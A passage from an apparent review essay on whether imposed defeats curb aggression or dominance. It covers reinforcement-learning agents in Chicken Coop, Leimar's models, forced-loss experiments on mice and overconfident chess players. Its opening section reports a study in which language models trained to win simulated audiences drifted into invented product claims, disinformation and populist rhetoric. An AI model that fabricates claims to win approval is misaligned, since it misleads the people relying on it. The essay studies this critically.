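| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

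Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In the exception, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell by more than a quarter even though the posts became more popular.

The increases look larger as percentages of the original rate. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 189%, but from a low starting point. Its misrepresentation in sales rose by 40%, from about 9 to 13 pitches in 1,024. The paper's abstract also pairs some gains with increases in harmful content from a different model or training method. For sales, it pairs Llama's 6.3-point gain from the simpler method with a 14% rise in misrepresentation from text feedback.

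People checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts for each kind of harmful content. They agreed with 80% of those on harmful encouragement and 90% of the rest. This accuracy is reasonable, but a few errors could matter when results differ by only a handful of messages.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by detailed personalities. The models again became more persuasive, and both populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales increased. But disinformation in elections didn't change and harmful encouragement fell slightly, on average across both models and both training methods, so the side effects depended partly on the audience that chose the winners.

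The gain in persuasion carried over to real people in the one case that El and Zou tested. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The test did not measure whether the false claims caused this preference.

The experiment is only partly about defeat, because the simpler method discarded the losing message. The model learned from its wins and never received a penalty for losing. Text feedback included the audience's criticism of losing messages, but harmful content increased with that method too. The tables compare the trained models only with the originals, so some of the change might come from the additional training rather than from competition. Researchers could separate the two effects by training another model on messages chosen at random.

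The simulated audience saw the messages but not the original descriptions or articles, so it couldn't tell when a model had invented a fact. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. If so, a designer could make false messages lose by adding people or programs that check each claim, since a loss can discourage deception only if the audience can detect it.

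## Dominance learned by simulated agents

To test for a dominance drive, researchers need a contest in which backing down can be the better choice. Chicken is one of the simplest such contests. As in the Hawk–Dove game, each player either escalates (hawk) or yields (dove), and the worst result comes when both escalate.

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned this into a group game called Chicken Coop. In each episode, the program sorts six agents into three random pairs, and each pair plays one round. An agent scores as follows:

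| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

Each agent sees only its opponent's number, from 0 to 5. It has its own neural network and learns from its points by a standard method. It gets no reward for rank.

Rachum and colleagues define aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which an agent plays hawk. One agent dominates another if its aggressiveness in their rounds together is more than 55 percentage points higher. For example, an agent that plays hawk 95% of the time dominates an opponent that does so 10% of the time.

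### A different pecking order in each group

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups of six agents, and each group settled into a stable hierarchy. The groups formed 248 different hierarchies, most of which appeared only once. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and 300 random draws from those would give about 245 different rankings, so it seems that the top agent in each group gets there by chance.

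The hierarchies depended on agents recognising each other, so the main result is about relations between known opponents. In a second experiment, the program replaced the opponent's number with a random one in some rounds. The more often agents saw the correct number, the more the two members of a pair differed in aggressiveness.

An agent at the top of such a hierarchy doesn't need a dominance drive to keep playing hawk. Its opponents yield, so it scores 5 by playing hawk and would score 0 by playing dove. Hierarchies can even form without any reward. Rachum and colleagues point to DomWorld, an older simulation of primate groups, where hierarchies emerge even though the agents only follow fixed rules about when to attack or flee.

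The hierarchies also resembled those of real animals. In groups of twelve agents and groups of twelve male mice, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. But Rachum and colleagues chose the learning rate for this comparison that gave the closest match, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks.

### When yielding pays

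Suppose an opponent plays hawk with probability *h*. The agent's average scores are

hawk: 5(1 − *h*) − 10*h* = 5 − 15*h*

dove: 0(1 − *h*) − 2*h* = −2*h*.

Yielding is better when −2*h* is greater than 5 − 15*h*, which is true when *h* exceeds 5/13, or about 38%. Rachum and colleagues don't report this threshold, but it follows from their payoffs.

A subordinate agent is right to yield, because its opponent plays hawk nearly all the time, far above the threshold. It still does badly, scoring −2 a round, whereas two agents that each played hawk 5/13 of the time would average about −0.77. The subordinate can't reach that average alone, because until its opponent starts to yield, it loses 10 points whenever it fights back.

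A designer could use the same threshold to engineer defeats. Suppose an agent plays a quarter of its training rounds against opponents that always play hawk and the rest against ordinary opponents that play hawk 20% of the time. If the agent can't tell the two kinds apart, it faces a hawk in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40% of rounds, just over the threshold, so it does best to yield to everyone. If it can tell them apart, it should yield only to the opponents that always play hawk.

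| Agent's behaviour | Score against constant hawks | Score against ordinary opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields only to constant hawks | −2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Yields to everyone | −2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Fights everyone | −10 | 2 | −1.0 |

Unbeatable opponents would therefore lower an agent's aggression in general only if it couldn't tell them from other opponents, or didn't learn to. Otherwise it would learn to yield to them and remain just as aggressive towards everyone else. An agent that became less aggressive in general would also lose 2.4 points each round it yielded to an ordinary opponent. If it kept learning after the constant hawks had gone, and still tried hawk now and then, it would have good reason to become aggressive again.

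Some agents can still learn to be aggressive when identities are hidden. By the same arithmetic, a group of six that can't recognise each other could settle into two agents that always play hawk and four that always play dove. Each hawk would meet the other hawk in only 20% of its rounds, so it would do better by fighting, while each dove would meet a hawk in 40% of its rounds and do better by yielding. *Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks* (2022) describes how learning can produce such fixed roles when the best choice depends on what others do. The hawks' aggression would be general, directed at all members of the group alike.

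### What carries over from one opponent to another

The calculation assumes that an agent either recognises an opponent perfectly or doesn't recognise it at all. A neural network can recognise an opponent partially, because learning about one opponent changes weights that it also uses for others. Two of the Chicken Coop results suggest that this happened.

In the experiment, 231 of the 248 hierarchies (93%) had no cycles, far more than chance would produce. Six agents form 15 pairs, and if an independent coin toss decided each pair's relationship, there would be 2^15 = 32,768 equally likely patterns. Only 720 of them, about 2%, have no cycles. Hermanussen, Dammhahn and colleagues (2023), in *Winner-loser effects improve social network efficiency between competitors*, likewise found that random contests between equals produced few orderly triples.

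An agent that dominated one opponent in Chicken Coop was evidently more likely to dominate others. Winning might have made it more aggressive in general, as in the winner effect. But random initial weights may have made some networks more inclined to play hawk from the start, so the count can't establish that winning was the cause.

Rachum and colleagues also tested whether a hierarchy could be passed to new agents. They kept some agents from a trained group and replaced the rest with untrained ones, which took the numbers of the agents they replaced. Only the new agents learned. Fidelity is the share of pairs of new agents in which the dominant agent has the same number as in the original group, so chance alone would give about 50%. With two experienced agents and four new ones, the median fidelity was 80%.

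Rachum and colleagues explain that experienced agents enforce the old order by playing hawk against their subordinates. But only rounds between two new agents counted towards fidelity, so what the new agents learned from the experienced ones must have affected how they treated each other.

If the experienced agents held ranks 2 and 5, the new agent at rank 1 would meet two experienced opponents that yield, and the one at rank 6 would meet two that fight. Those at ranks 3 and 4 would each meet one that yields and one that fights. If these experiences carry over, rank 1 will dominate the other new agents and rank 6 will submit to them, as before. Ranks 3 and 4 have had the same experience, so either is equally likely to dominate the other. Under this explanation, the expected fidelity, averaged over every way of placing the two experienced agents, is 75%, close to the reported figure.

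In Chicken Coop, a new agent that always lost to two unyielding opponents apparently became more submissive towards others that had never beaten it. This is the best evidence from Chicken Coop that imposed losses can have a general effect. However, the same process made other new agents more dominant. Rachum and colleagues didn't measure how much of either effect would persist in another group.

That last question is hard to answer with Chicken Coop. An agent's only information about an opponent is a number from 0 to 5, so any stranger has to take a former opponent's number. A trained agent will then treat the stranger as that opponent.

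### Separating the general from the specific

Biologists have built models in which the amount of carry-over is an explicit number. Olof Leimar, a zoologist at Stockholm University, developed a series of them using actor–critic learning, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. The main version discussed here is from Leimar and Bshary (2022), *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*.

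Simulated animals meet in pairs and choose to be aggressive or submissive. An animal's preference for aggression against a particular opponent is

preference = *f* × *θ*(general) + (1 − *f*) × *θ*(opponent) + *γ* × *ξ*,

and its probability of being aggressive is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−preference)).

The weight *θ*(general) applies to every opponent, and *θ*(opponent) applies only to the current one. The animal gets a noisy impression, *ξ*, of how its strength compares with the opponent's, and *γ* sets how much that impression matters. The generalisation parameter, *f*, runs from 0, where the animal learns about each opponent separately, to 1, where it applies what it learns equally to all opponents.

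The reward estimate has the same structure:

estimated reward = *f* × *w*(general) + (1 − *f*) × *w*(opponent) + *g* × *ξ*.

An animal receives a fixed built-in reward for being aggressive. When both animals are aggressive, they fight, and each also receives a penalty of about e^(opponent's strength − own strength). The penalty is 1 against an equal and 2.7 against an opponent one unit stronger.

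After each round, the animal compares the reward it received with its estimate. In standard actor–critic learning, this difference, *δ*, changes both sets of weights. After an aggressive act, the updates for these formulas are:

- *w*(general) changes by *α*(w) × *f* × *δ*, and *w*(opponent) by *α*(w) × (1 − *f*) × *δ*.
- *θ*(general) changes by *α*(θ) × *f* × (1 − *p*) × *δ*, and *θ*(opponent) by *α*(θ) × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*) × *δ*.

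The two *α*s are learning rates. After a submissive act, −*p* replaces (1 − *p*), so a disappointing result makes submission less likely. *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* (2019) relates the critic's update to an influential model of classical conditioning and to the hypothesis that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicted reward.

Suppose an animal has *f* = 0.25, *α*(θ) = 20, a built-in reward of 0.9 and an estimated reward of 0. Both of its *θ* weights start at 2 and it has no impression of its opponent's strength, so its probability of being aggressive is 88%. It then fights an opponent one unit stronger and receives a reward of 0.9 − 2.72 = −1.82. The update lowers its probability of aggression to 33% against that opponent, but only to 85% against a stranger.

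The factor *f* enters twice, once when the animal learns and once when it acts. The change in preference towards a stranger, as a share of the change towards the opponent it fought, is

*f*² / (*f*² + (1 − *f*)²).

This is less than 1% when *f* is 0.08, 10% when *f* is 0.25, and 50% when *f* is 0.5. A single defeat therefore has little general effect unless *f* is large. But every defeat lowers the same general weight, so losses to many different opponents can add up to a noticeable change. If agents in a training league learned this way, losses to a varied set of exploiters would lower their general aggression more than repeated losses to one exploiter they had already learned to avoid.

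### Contests against strangers

Leimar and Bshary let *f*, the learning rates and the built-in reward evolve over thousands of generations. The simulated animals lived in groups of eight, and each pair had up to ten contests. Fighting caused damage, which weakened an animal and raised its risk of dying. The 12 versions of the simulation differed in how much of the animals' reproduction depended on rank and how strongly reproduction favoured the top ranks.

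Hierarchies formed in all 12. Most pairs settled their relationship in their first contest, and stronger animals usually ranked higher, with average correlations between strength and rank of 0.75 to 0.89. In Chicken Coop, by contrast, the agents are equally strong and the order is close to random.

To test for winner and loser effects, Leimar and Bshary matched each survivor with an inexperienced opponent of exactly equal strength. The survivors had recovered from their damage but kept what they had learned. Those from the top ranks won more than half of these contests and those from the lower ranks won fewer, and the loser effect was clearly stronger. Raising *f* to 0.5 in one version made top-ranked animals fight more and bottom-ranked ones fight less.

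These results concern a general tendency, because the opponents were strangers and the survivors differed only in experience. The top-ranked animals also took the most damage, so a history of winning left them ready to fight hard against an equal. That resembles a dominance drive, but Leimar and Bshary didn't calculate whether these animals would have done better by yielding.

The effect may also be a matter of confidence. *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner-loser effects* (2023) proposes that animals revise an estimate of their own ability after each contest. A loser would then yield to strangers because it thinks it is weak, even though it still wants to win as much as before. In Leimar and Bshary's test, the losers' new opponents were their equals, so a low estimate of their own chances would have been wrong.

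Loser effects were strongest when only the top-ranked animal benefited from its rank and most reproduction didn't depend on rank. Leimar and Bshary call this an "opt-out" loser effect because low-ranked animals had little to gain from fighting and could still reproduce if they avoided it. When reproduction depended entirely on rank and each step up the hierarchy helped, losers kept competing and the effect was much weaker.

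When Leimar and Bshary removed all penalties for fighting, the simulated animals never stopped fighting and no hierarchy formed. Games that score surrender the same as defeat create a similar situation. Leimar and McNamara describe an extreme natural case in honeybees, where at most one newly emerged queen can inherit the colony. A queen that backs down has no later chance to reproduce, so the queens fight to the death.

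### An inherited reward for aggression

The built-in reward for aggression is the part of Leimar's models that most resembles a drive. An animal receives it for the aggressive act itself, whoever the opponent is. Wins and losses during the animal's life change the *θ* and *w* weights but not this reward.

*Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) examined how dominance evolves in simulated animals. Under local competition, animals competed with members of their own group for a fixed number of offspring, so each gained from the others' failure. Under global competition, only the resources an animal obtained for itself mattered. In some versions of the model, damage from fighting also made an animal a worse parent.

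| Competition | Damage harms parenting | Generalisation, *f* | Built-in reward for aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | No | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Global | Yes | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Local | No | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Local | Yes | 0.25 | 0.94 |

An animal with a built-in reward of 0.95 gains from a fight, as measured by its own rewards, if it is stronger than its opponent by more than 0.05 units (−ln 0.95). With a reward of 0.57, it needs an advantage of 0.56 units, which is more than the standard deviation of strength in the population. Animals fought about ten times as much in the third version in the table as in the second.

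The animals also started life highly aggressive, with evolved preferences that gave them at least a 98% probability of attacking an opponent that appeared equally strong. Learning then reduced this probability, mainly towards opponents that beat them. Selection by relative success within a group thus produced animals that generalised more from their wins and losses but also had a larger built-in reward for aggression. This agrees with the experiments of Wang, Hughes and colleagues, in which the selection rule largely determined whether agents evolved selfish or cooperative rewards.

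### Why competition favours stubborn learners

An agent's opponents often learn too, which can make stubbornness an advantage. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a group of five. In each round, every member chooses one of two actions and scores a point for each other member that chooses the opposite one. If all five choose at random, each scores an average of 2 points a round.

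Now suppose that one member always chooses the second action while the other four learn from their scores. Let *p* be the probability that a learner chooses the second action. A learner that chooses the first action scores 3*p* + 1 on average, and one that chooses the second scores 3(1 − *p*). The learners adjust until these averages are equal, at *p* = 1/3. The stubborn member then scores 4 × 2/3 = 2.67 points on average, a third more than before, because the others have learned from its behaviour to choose the opposite action more often.

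The same logic applies in Chicken. An agent that always plays hawk against a learning opponent scores poorly in some rounds, but once the opponent learns to yield, it scores 5 every time. Being stubborn is a good strategy unless the opponent holds out long enough.

McNamara and colleagues show that such an advantage can lead to the evolution of biased learners. In their version of the Hawk–Dove game, a prize worth *V* counts as *V*e^(−*a*) to the learner and an injury that costs *C* counts as *C*e^*a*. A negative *a* therefore makes the prize seem larger and the injury smaller. In a population of unbiased learners, hawk and dove pay equally well when the share of hawk moves is *V*/*C*. With the bias, they only appear to pay equally well, at a share of

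(*V*/*C*) × e^(−2*a*).

With *V* = 2 and *C* = 4, unbiased learners play hawk 50% of the time. If *a* is −0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, the share rises to 61%. Hawk then actually earns an average of 0.17 points a round, and dove earns 0.39. These learners keep escalating even though yielding earns more, which meets that part of the definition of a dominance drive. More defeats would not remove the bias, because the learner would underestimate the points lost in each one.

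The bias applies to the action, whoever the opponent is. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (2021), an earlier study by three of the same biologists, also modelled groups whose members don't recognise each other. According to McNamara and colleagues, it found that selection favours overvaluing the rewards of the less cooperative action, which in this game is hawk.

But competition doesn't always favour aggression. When McNamara and colleagues let fighting ability evolve, a subgroup of very poor fighters appeared and quickly learned not to play hawk. They avoided the drawbacks of being good at fighting, which gave them an advantage outside the contest. The pressure for individuals to develop different learning biases was very weak in the Hawk–Dove game, and it generally weakens as groups get larger. *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to simulate large populations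 of learners in simple games, which could show how far such effects persist at that scale.

The advantage of being stubborn disappears if the opponents can't learn. Frozen agents, like the saved copies in AlphaStar's league, never become more submissive, however long the learner attacks them. So in a game where fighting reduces an agent's reward, a designer who wants defeats to discourage needless escalation would do better with frozen opponents that fight back than with opponents that learn alongside the agent and might learn to yield to it.

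## Imposed losses in mice and repeated losses in chess players

The designer of a simulation can choose how much a defeat affects an agent's later contests with new opponents, but researchers who study living animals have to measure it. Their closest equivalent to an engineered defeat is a procedure that makes a dominant mouse lose to cagemates it normally beats.

### Forty losses in a tube

In the tube test, two mice enter a transparent tube from opposite ends and meet in the middle. The tube is 3 cm wide, so they can't pass each other, and the mouse that backs out loses. Researchers test every pair in a cage of four and rank each mouse by how many cagemates it beats.

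In *Neural mechanism underlying depressive-like state associated with social status loss*, Fan, Chang and colleagues (2023) used this test in Hailan Hu's laboratory at Zhejiang University. They waited until the ranks in a cage had been stable for at least four days, then made the top mouse lose to its subordinates by blocking their end of the tube. The subordinate couldn't back out, so it had to push forward until the top mouse gave way. Each top mouse lost ten of these trials a day for four days. On the fifth day, the researchers removed the block and ran the ordinary test again.

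After these 40 losses, the former top mice had fallen to the bottom ranks of their cages. They pushed much less and retreated more often. A force gauge attached to the block showed that their resistance had also faded during the procedure. Fan and colleagues describe the lower rank as stable, and some of the accompanying changes in behaviour were still present 14 days later.

As a control, other top-ranked mice ran through the unblocked tube ten times a day for four days without meeting an opponent. They did as well in later contests as they had before, so handling and time in the tube can't explain the change.

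Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the microbiota-gut-brain axis shaped by social status loss*, repeated the procedure with 13 dominant mice. Ten (76.92%) became subordinate and one kept the top rank. The other two fell into neither group, according to the published percentages. Mice that only walked through the tube kept their rank.

Each forced loss for the top mouse was also a forced win for a subordinate, so the top mouse may have fallen in rank within the cage because it became more timid, because the subordinates became bolder, or both. Fan and colleagues therefore also tested the demoted mice against mice from other cages, and the demoted mice won fewer of these contests than before. This is strong evidence that the losses changed the top mice themselves and that the effect extended to new opponents.

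The effect also extended to another kind of contest. The researchers put each group of four mice in a cage with an ice-cold floor and one heated nest with room for a single mouse. Higher-ranked mice normally occupy the nest for longer, but the demoted mice now spent significantly less time in it.

The forced losses had not injured these mice or changed how much they moved around an open arena, so they were probably still strong enough to compete for the nest. If so, they gave up something valuable that they could have kept, which is the opposite problem to a drive to dominate.

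### Why one loss may not be enough

A single forced loss did not change the rank of the seven normal adult mice tested in *An Adolescent Sensitive Period for Social Dominance Hierarchy Plasticity* (Bicks, Peng and colleagues, 2021). The researchers made the top mouse in each cage lose once to the third-ranked mouse, then tested the whole cage again 24 hours later.

Seven adult mice that lacked the gene for Lynx1 became significantly less dominant. Lynx1 is a protein that limits how easily the adult brain's cortex changes with experience. Normal adolescent mice, about 35 days old, also became less dominant after one forced loss.

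A top-ranked mouse can only move down, so an unstable hierarchy could lower its rank even if losing had no effect. Valproic acid, a drug that restores some juvenile plasticity, made adult hierarchies less stable even without forced losses. But mice without Lynx1 had hierarchies about as stable as those of normal mice before the forced loss, so instability is a less likely explanation for their drop in rank.

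The two laboratories' results are compatible, because Fan and colleagues imposed 40 losses to three opponents and Bicks and colleagues imposed only one loss. The small effects of single defeats also add up in Leimar's models. Neither experiment tested numbers in between, so we don't know how many losses it takes to lower a normal adult's rank.

Other biological differences may protect an animal's rank. Yang and colleagues gave seven mice antibiotics to remove most of their gut bacteria before the forced losses. Only two of them became subordinate, compared with ten of the 13 untreated mice. They report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.035), but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives about 0.06 for the same counts. The protective effect therefore needs to be confirmed in more animals.

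### Losing to an equal

A mouse can also lose rank at home after an ordinary defeat elsewhere. Asian Scientist's *Why Your Brain Feels Losses More Deeply Than Wins* (2026) reported on experiments by Mao-Ting Hsu, Jeffery Wickens and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). According to the article, the primary paper is *Cholinergic interneurons of the dorsomedial striatum mediate winner-loser effects*, published in *iScience*.

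The researchers held contests between dominant mice from different cages, and between subordinate mice from different cages. Dominant mice that lost dropped in rank in their own cages, often losing to cagemates they used to beat. Subordinates that won became more likely to beat higher-ranked cagemates.

The team then removed cholinergic interneurons, a small group of cells in a brain region that helps animals adapt their behaviour when circumstances change. Dominant mice without these cells kept their rank at home after losing to outsiders, but subordinates without them still rose in rank after winning.

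The experimenters did not choose the winners in these contests, so the dominant mice that lost might have been weaker or already in decline. Weakness or decline alone would not explain why removing the cells protected losers from falling in rank, so the comparison supports a real effect of losing.

OIST's *The loser's brain* suggests that the winner effect comes from learning about rewards, whereas the loser effect comes from a decision about how to act in a changed situation. This is an interpretation of what happened when the researchers removed one type of cell, and the experiment didn't test it directly. If it is right, models that use one learning rule for both effects leave out something important about defeat.

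In one of Fan and colleagues' comparison groups, top-ranked mice that repeatedly lost to three dominant mice from other cages learned to retreat from those three but still beat their own cagemates. The OIST mice also lost to dominant outsiders, but their rank in their own cages fell. This conflict is unresolved, so an ordinary loss to an equal can't be relied on to reduce dominance in general.

### The cost of losing status

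Fan and colleagues used two standard tests for behaviour that resembles depression. In the forced swim test, they put each mouse in water and measured how long it floated without trying to escape, which researchers often interpret as giving up. In the other, they offered the mice plain and sugared water. A weaker preference for the sugared water suggests that an animal gets less pleasure from rewards.

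The demoted mice floated for longer and had a weaker preference for sugar. They also spent more time alone in their home cage, and their cagemates chased them more often. The increase in floating was still significant 14 days after the forced losses.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the harm came from losing unexpectedly, to an opponent the mouse used to beat. Low rank alone was not the cause, since rank in a stable hierarchy didn't predict performance in either test. Mice that were used to losing to the same opponents showed no depressive-like behaviour after the researchers arranged 40 further losses. Nor did mice that lost to a mechanical stopper instead of another mouse.

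Their recordings from the lateral habenula, a brain region that responds to unpleasant events and missing rewards, support this explanation. Activity there rose when a former subordinate pushed the top mouse, but not when an opponent that usually won did so. The response to being pushed weakened over the four days, as it should if the mouse was learning to expect the pushes. But the response when the mouse left the tube did not weaken, so at least part of the reaction to defeat persisted.

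To find out whether the fall in rank and the depressive-like behaviour had to occur together, the researchers changed the mice's brain activity during or after the forced losses.

| Treatment | Rank in the home cage | Depressive-like behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Forced losses only | Fell | Increased |
| Habenula silenced during the forced losses | Still fell | Significantly reduced |
| Ketamine, a fast-acting antidepressant, after the losses | Partly recovered the next day | Reduced within an hour |
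| Ten wins after the losses, induced by stimulating the prefrontal cortex | Recovered in most mice | Reduced |
| The same stimulation without any contests | Stayed low | Not reduced |

The mice with a silenced habenula still lost rank but showed much less of the depressive-like behaviour, so the two effects are at least partly separable. But they also influence each other. When the researchers stimulated the habenula in high-ranking mice, the animals retreated more and lost to their subordinates, so a defeat can produce a state that makes the next defeat more likely.

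Winning may help to reverse that state. In *Astrocyte-derived dominance winning reverses chronic stress-induced depressive behaviors* (2024), Noh, Oh and colleagues repeatedly restrained mice for three weeks, which caused depressive-like behaviour and made them lose more often in the tube. Stimulating support cells in the prefrontal cortex then helped these mice win. After a series of wins, they behaved much like unstressed mice, whereas stimulation without contests did not help. However, the drop in the stressed mice's own floating time from before to after the wins was not statistically significant, which weakens the evidence.

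Stress without any imposed social defeats also made the mice in that study less dominant. A designer who saw an animal become less assertive after losing could therefore mistake a general effect of stress for better judgement of when to compete.

All of these experiments used male mice, and Fan and colleagues note that their procedure works only on relatively dominant animals. Their results show that imposed losses can lower such animals' rank, make them less competitive in general, and harm their welfare. They don't show that the animals became better at judging which contests to avoid.

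### Chess players with years of feedback

Researchers have to infer a mouse's expectation of winning from its behaviour and brain activity, whereas chess players can say how good they think they are, and their Elo ratings provide a public standard to compare this with. After each rated game, a player's rating rises if they did better than the two players' ratings predicted and falls if they did worse.

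In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025), Heck, Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries. The players were 5 to 88 years old and had an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, they believed their ability was 89 Elo points above their actual rating.

Under the standard Elo formula, an advantage of 89 points over an opponent gives an expected score of

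1 / (1 + 10^(−89/400)) ≈ 63%,

where a draw counts as half a win. Against an equally rated opponent, the correct figure is 50%, so the players were overconfident by about 13 percentage points. This is close to the 14 points by which language models overrated their chances after their opening speeches against copies of themselves.

These players must have lost often, since the average score across all chess games is always 50%, as it was in the Capture the Flag population. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) explain in *Overconfidence in Tournaments* that most tournaments also match players with similar scores after the first round, so players who keep winning soon meet stronger opponents and those who keep losing meet weaker ones.

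A few games are not enough to reveal an error of this size. Suppose a player expects to score 63% against equals but really scores 50%. Over 16 games, the player expects about 10 points and gets about 8. If there are no draws, chance alone typically moves the total by 2 points, so a bad tournament is easy to dismiss as bad luck. Over 64 games, the gap grows to 8 points, but chance typically moves the total by only 4. Most people with nearly two decades of tournament experience have probably played far more games than that, and their ratings track the results.

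### Other explanations for the 89 points

An improving player's rating can lag behind their strength because it depends partly on games they played when they were weaker, so some of the players might have been right about their ability. If their claims had been accurate on average and their ratings had needed only a year to catch up, roughly half of them should have reached the rating they claimed. Heck and colleagues found that only 11.3% of the overconfident players had done so a year later.

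This result rules out a short lag as the main explanation, but lag could still account for part of the gap. A player rated 1,500 might have a true strength of 1,560 and claim 1,589. That player would be overestimating by 29 points rather than 89, but would still miss the claimed rating after the official one caught up. The share of players who reached their claimed rating doesn't measure how many came close.

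Heck and colleagues also found signs of overconfidence in every sociodemographic group they studied. A lag in ratings should make players look overconfident mainly in groups whose members are improving. Declining players should have ratings that are too high for their current strength, so an accurate self-assessment would look underconfident.

Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while the top-rated players were well calibrated. Random error in the ratings could produce some of this pattern, since a player whose rating is low because of a few unlucky results will seem to overestimate their ability. But players with lucky results should seem to underestimate theirs, and the two effects should roughly cancel out across all players, so random error can't easily explain an average overestimate of 89 points.

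The players who stay in chess may also differ from those who leave. If repeated defeats convince some people that they are poor players and they quit, a survey of active players will miss many of those whose self-assessment changed. The top players' good calibration might come from learning more from their results, or people who judge themselves accurately might be more likely to reach the top.

The study shows that a large error can remain after years of frequent, fair losses. It had no comparison group that played without ratings, so it can't show whether feedback reduced overconfidence from an even higher level.

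### Paying players for accurate forecasts

Some players might have overstated their ability, either to impress others or because they were thinking of their best games. Park and Santos-Pinto had reduced this problem in an earlier study by paying players for accurate forecasts. They surveyed people at two Texas Hold'em poker tournaments in California and one chess tournament in Portugal. Before play began, each participant predicted what percentage of the field they would finish ahead of.

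The chess players could earn €10 minus the square of their forecast error in whole percentage points, so a forecast that was 3 points off earned €1, and one 4 or more points off earned nothing. The poker players' payments followed the same principle. Participants also chose between a fixed payment and several bets on how high they would finish.

| | Poker | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of final position | 7 to 10 percentiles | 6 to 7 percentiles |
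| Players choosing bets that required a finish in the top half | 78.6% (second tournament) | 63.8% |
| Did the forecasts predict who would do better? | No | Yes |

Both groups were overconfident even though accuracy could earn them money. The incentive was modest, however, because a forecast had to be very close to earn anything. The chess players' bets also provided weaker evidence than their forecasts, and only 64.5% of the players in that tournament returned the survey.

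The games differed mainly in how informative the players' forecasts were. Poker players' forecasts were no better than random guesses at identifying who would do well, whereas stronger chess players generally predicted better results for themselves than weaker ones did. Luck matters more in a poker tournament, and poker players usually know less about their opponents. Yet the average overestimate was only slightly smaller in chess. Better information seems to have helped the chess players judge how they ranked against each other without removing their shared optimism.

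Chess players with higher ratings made smaller errors, as in the later survey by Heck and colleagues. Park and Santos-Pinto connect this with the hypothesis of the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning that people with little skill also lack the knowledge to recognise their lack of skill. But part of this pattern arises automatically because forecasts can't go below 0% or above 99%, so a player who is likely to finish last has almost no room to guess too low.

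In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Dunning calls overconfidence inevitable but manageable. Laboratory results are more mixed. Park and Santos-Pinto describe a study by Clark and Friesen in which people forecast how they would rank in two unfamiliar tasks. Participants overestimated their performance in three of 12 sessions, underestimated it in two, and showed no clear bias in the other seven. Paying participants for accuracy did not improve their forecasts.

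A lack of information only partly explains the chess players' overconfident forecasts. The organisers had posted everyone's rating at the entrance, and the survey asked players what share of the field had a lower rating than theirs. Park and Santos-Pinto found that the players would have made better forecasts if they had used what they knew about the competition. *Unskilled and optimistic* likewise reports that people with an accurate idea of their relative skill still made overconfident predictions. More losses would have given such players more evidence of something they already knew but didn't use in their forecasts.

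## Whether a loss changes an agent's estimates, behaviour or aims

The chess players remained overconfident after years of losses, whereas 40 losses made dominant mice retreat even from strangers. The two results are hard to compare because the researchers measured beliefs in the players and behaviour in the mice. A loss can change a learner's estimate of its chances, its behaviour towards one opponent or all of them, or, less directly, the rewards it learns from.

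| Case | Estimate of success | Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft league | Not reported | Main agents became harder to beat | Same throughout |
| Capture the Flag population | Not measured | Agents defended their base more | Evolved between agents |
| Language models in debates | Rose during the debate | Not tested | No training took place |
| Language model with a confidence reward | Became much more accurate | Gave about as many correct answers | Rewritten by the designers |
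| Chicken Coop | Not measured | Agents yielded to opponents that fought back, and apparently to some others | Same throughout |
| Demoted mice | Not measured directly | Mice retreated more, even from strangers | Unknown |
| Chess players | 89 Elo points too high | Not studied | Unknown |

The reward changed in two cases, but losing did not change it directly in either. Weaker Capture the Flag agents copied the reward weights of stronger ones, and Damani and colleagues wrote the confidence reward themselves.

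### The learning signal after a win or a loss

Take a game that pays +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and an agent that wins a share *w* of its matches. After each match, the value function moves a small step towards the result:

new *V* = *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*),

where *r* is the result and *α* is the learning rate. The average result is *w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1, so the average step is *α*(2*w* − 1 − *V*). This is zero when *V* equals 2*w* − 1, which is where the estimate settles if the win rate stays the same. The errors are then

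after a win: 1 − (2*w* − 1) = 2(1 − *w*)

after a loss: −1 − (2*w* − 1) = −2*w*.

| Win rate | Settled value | Error after a win | Error after a loss | Sum of errors from wins in 100 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | +0.2 | −1.8 | 18 |
| 50% | 0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 50 |
| 30% | −0.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 | 42 |

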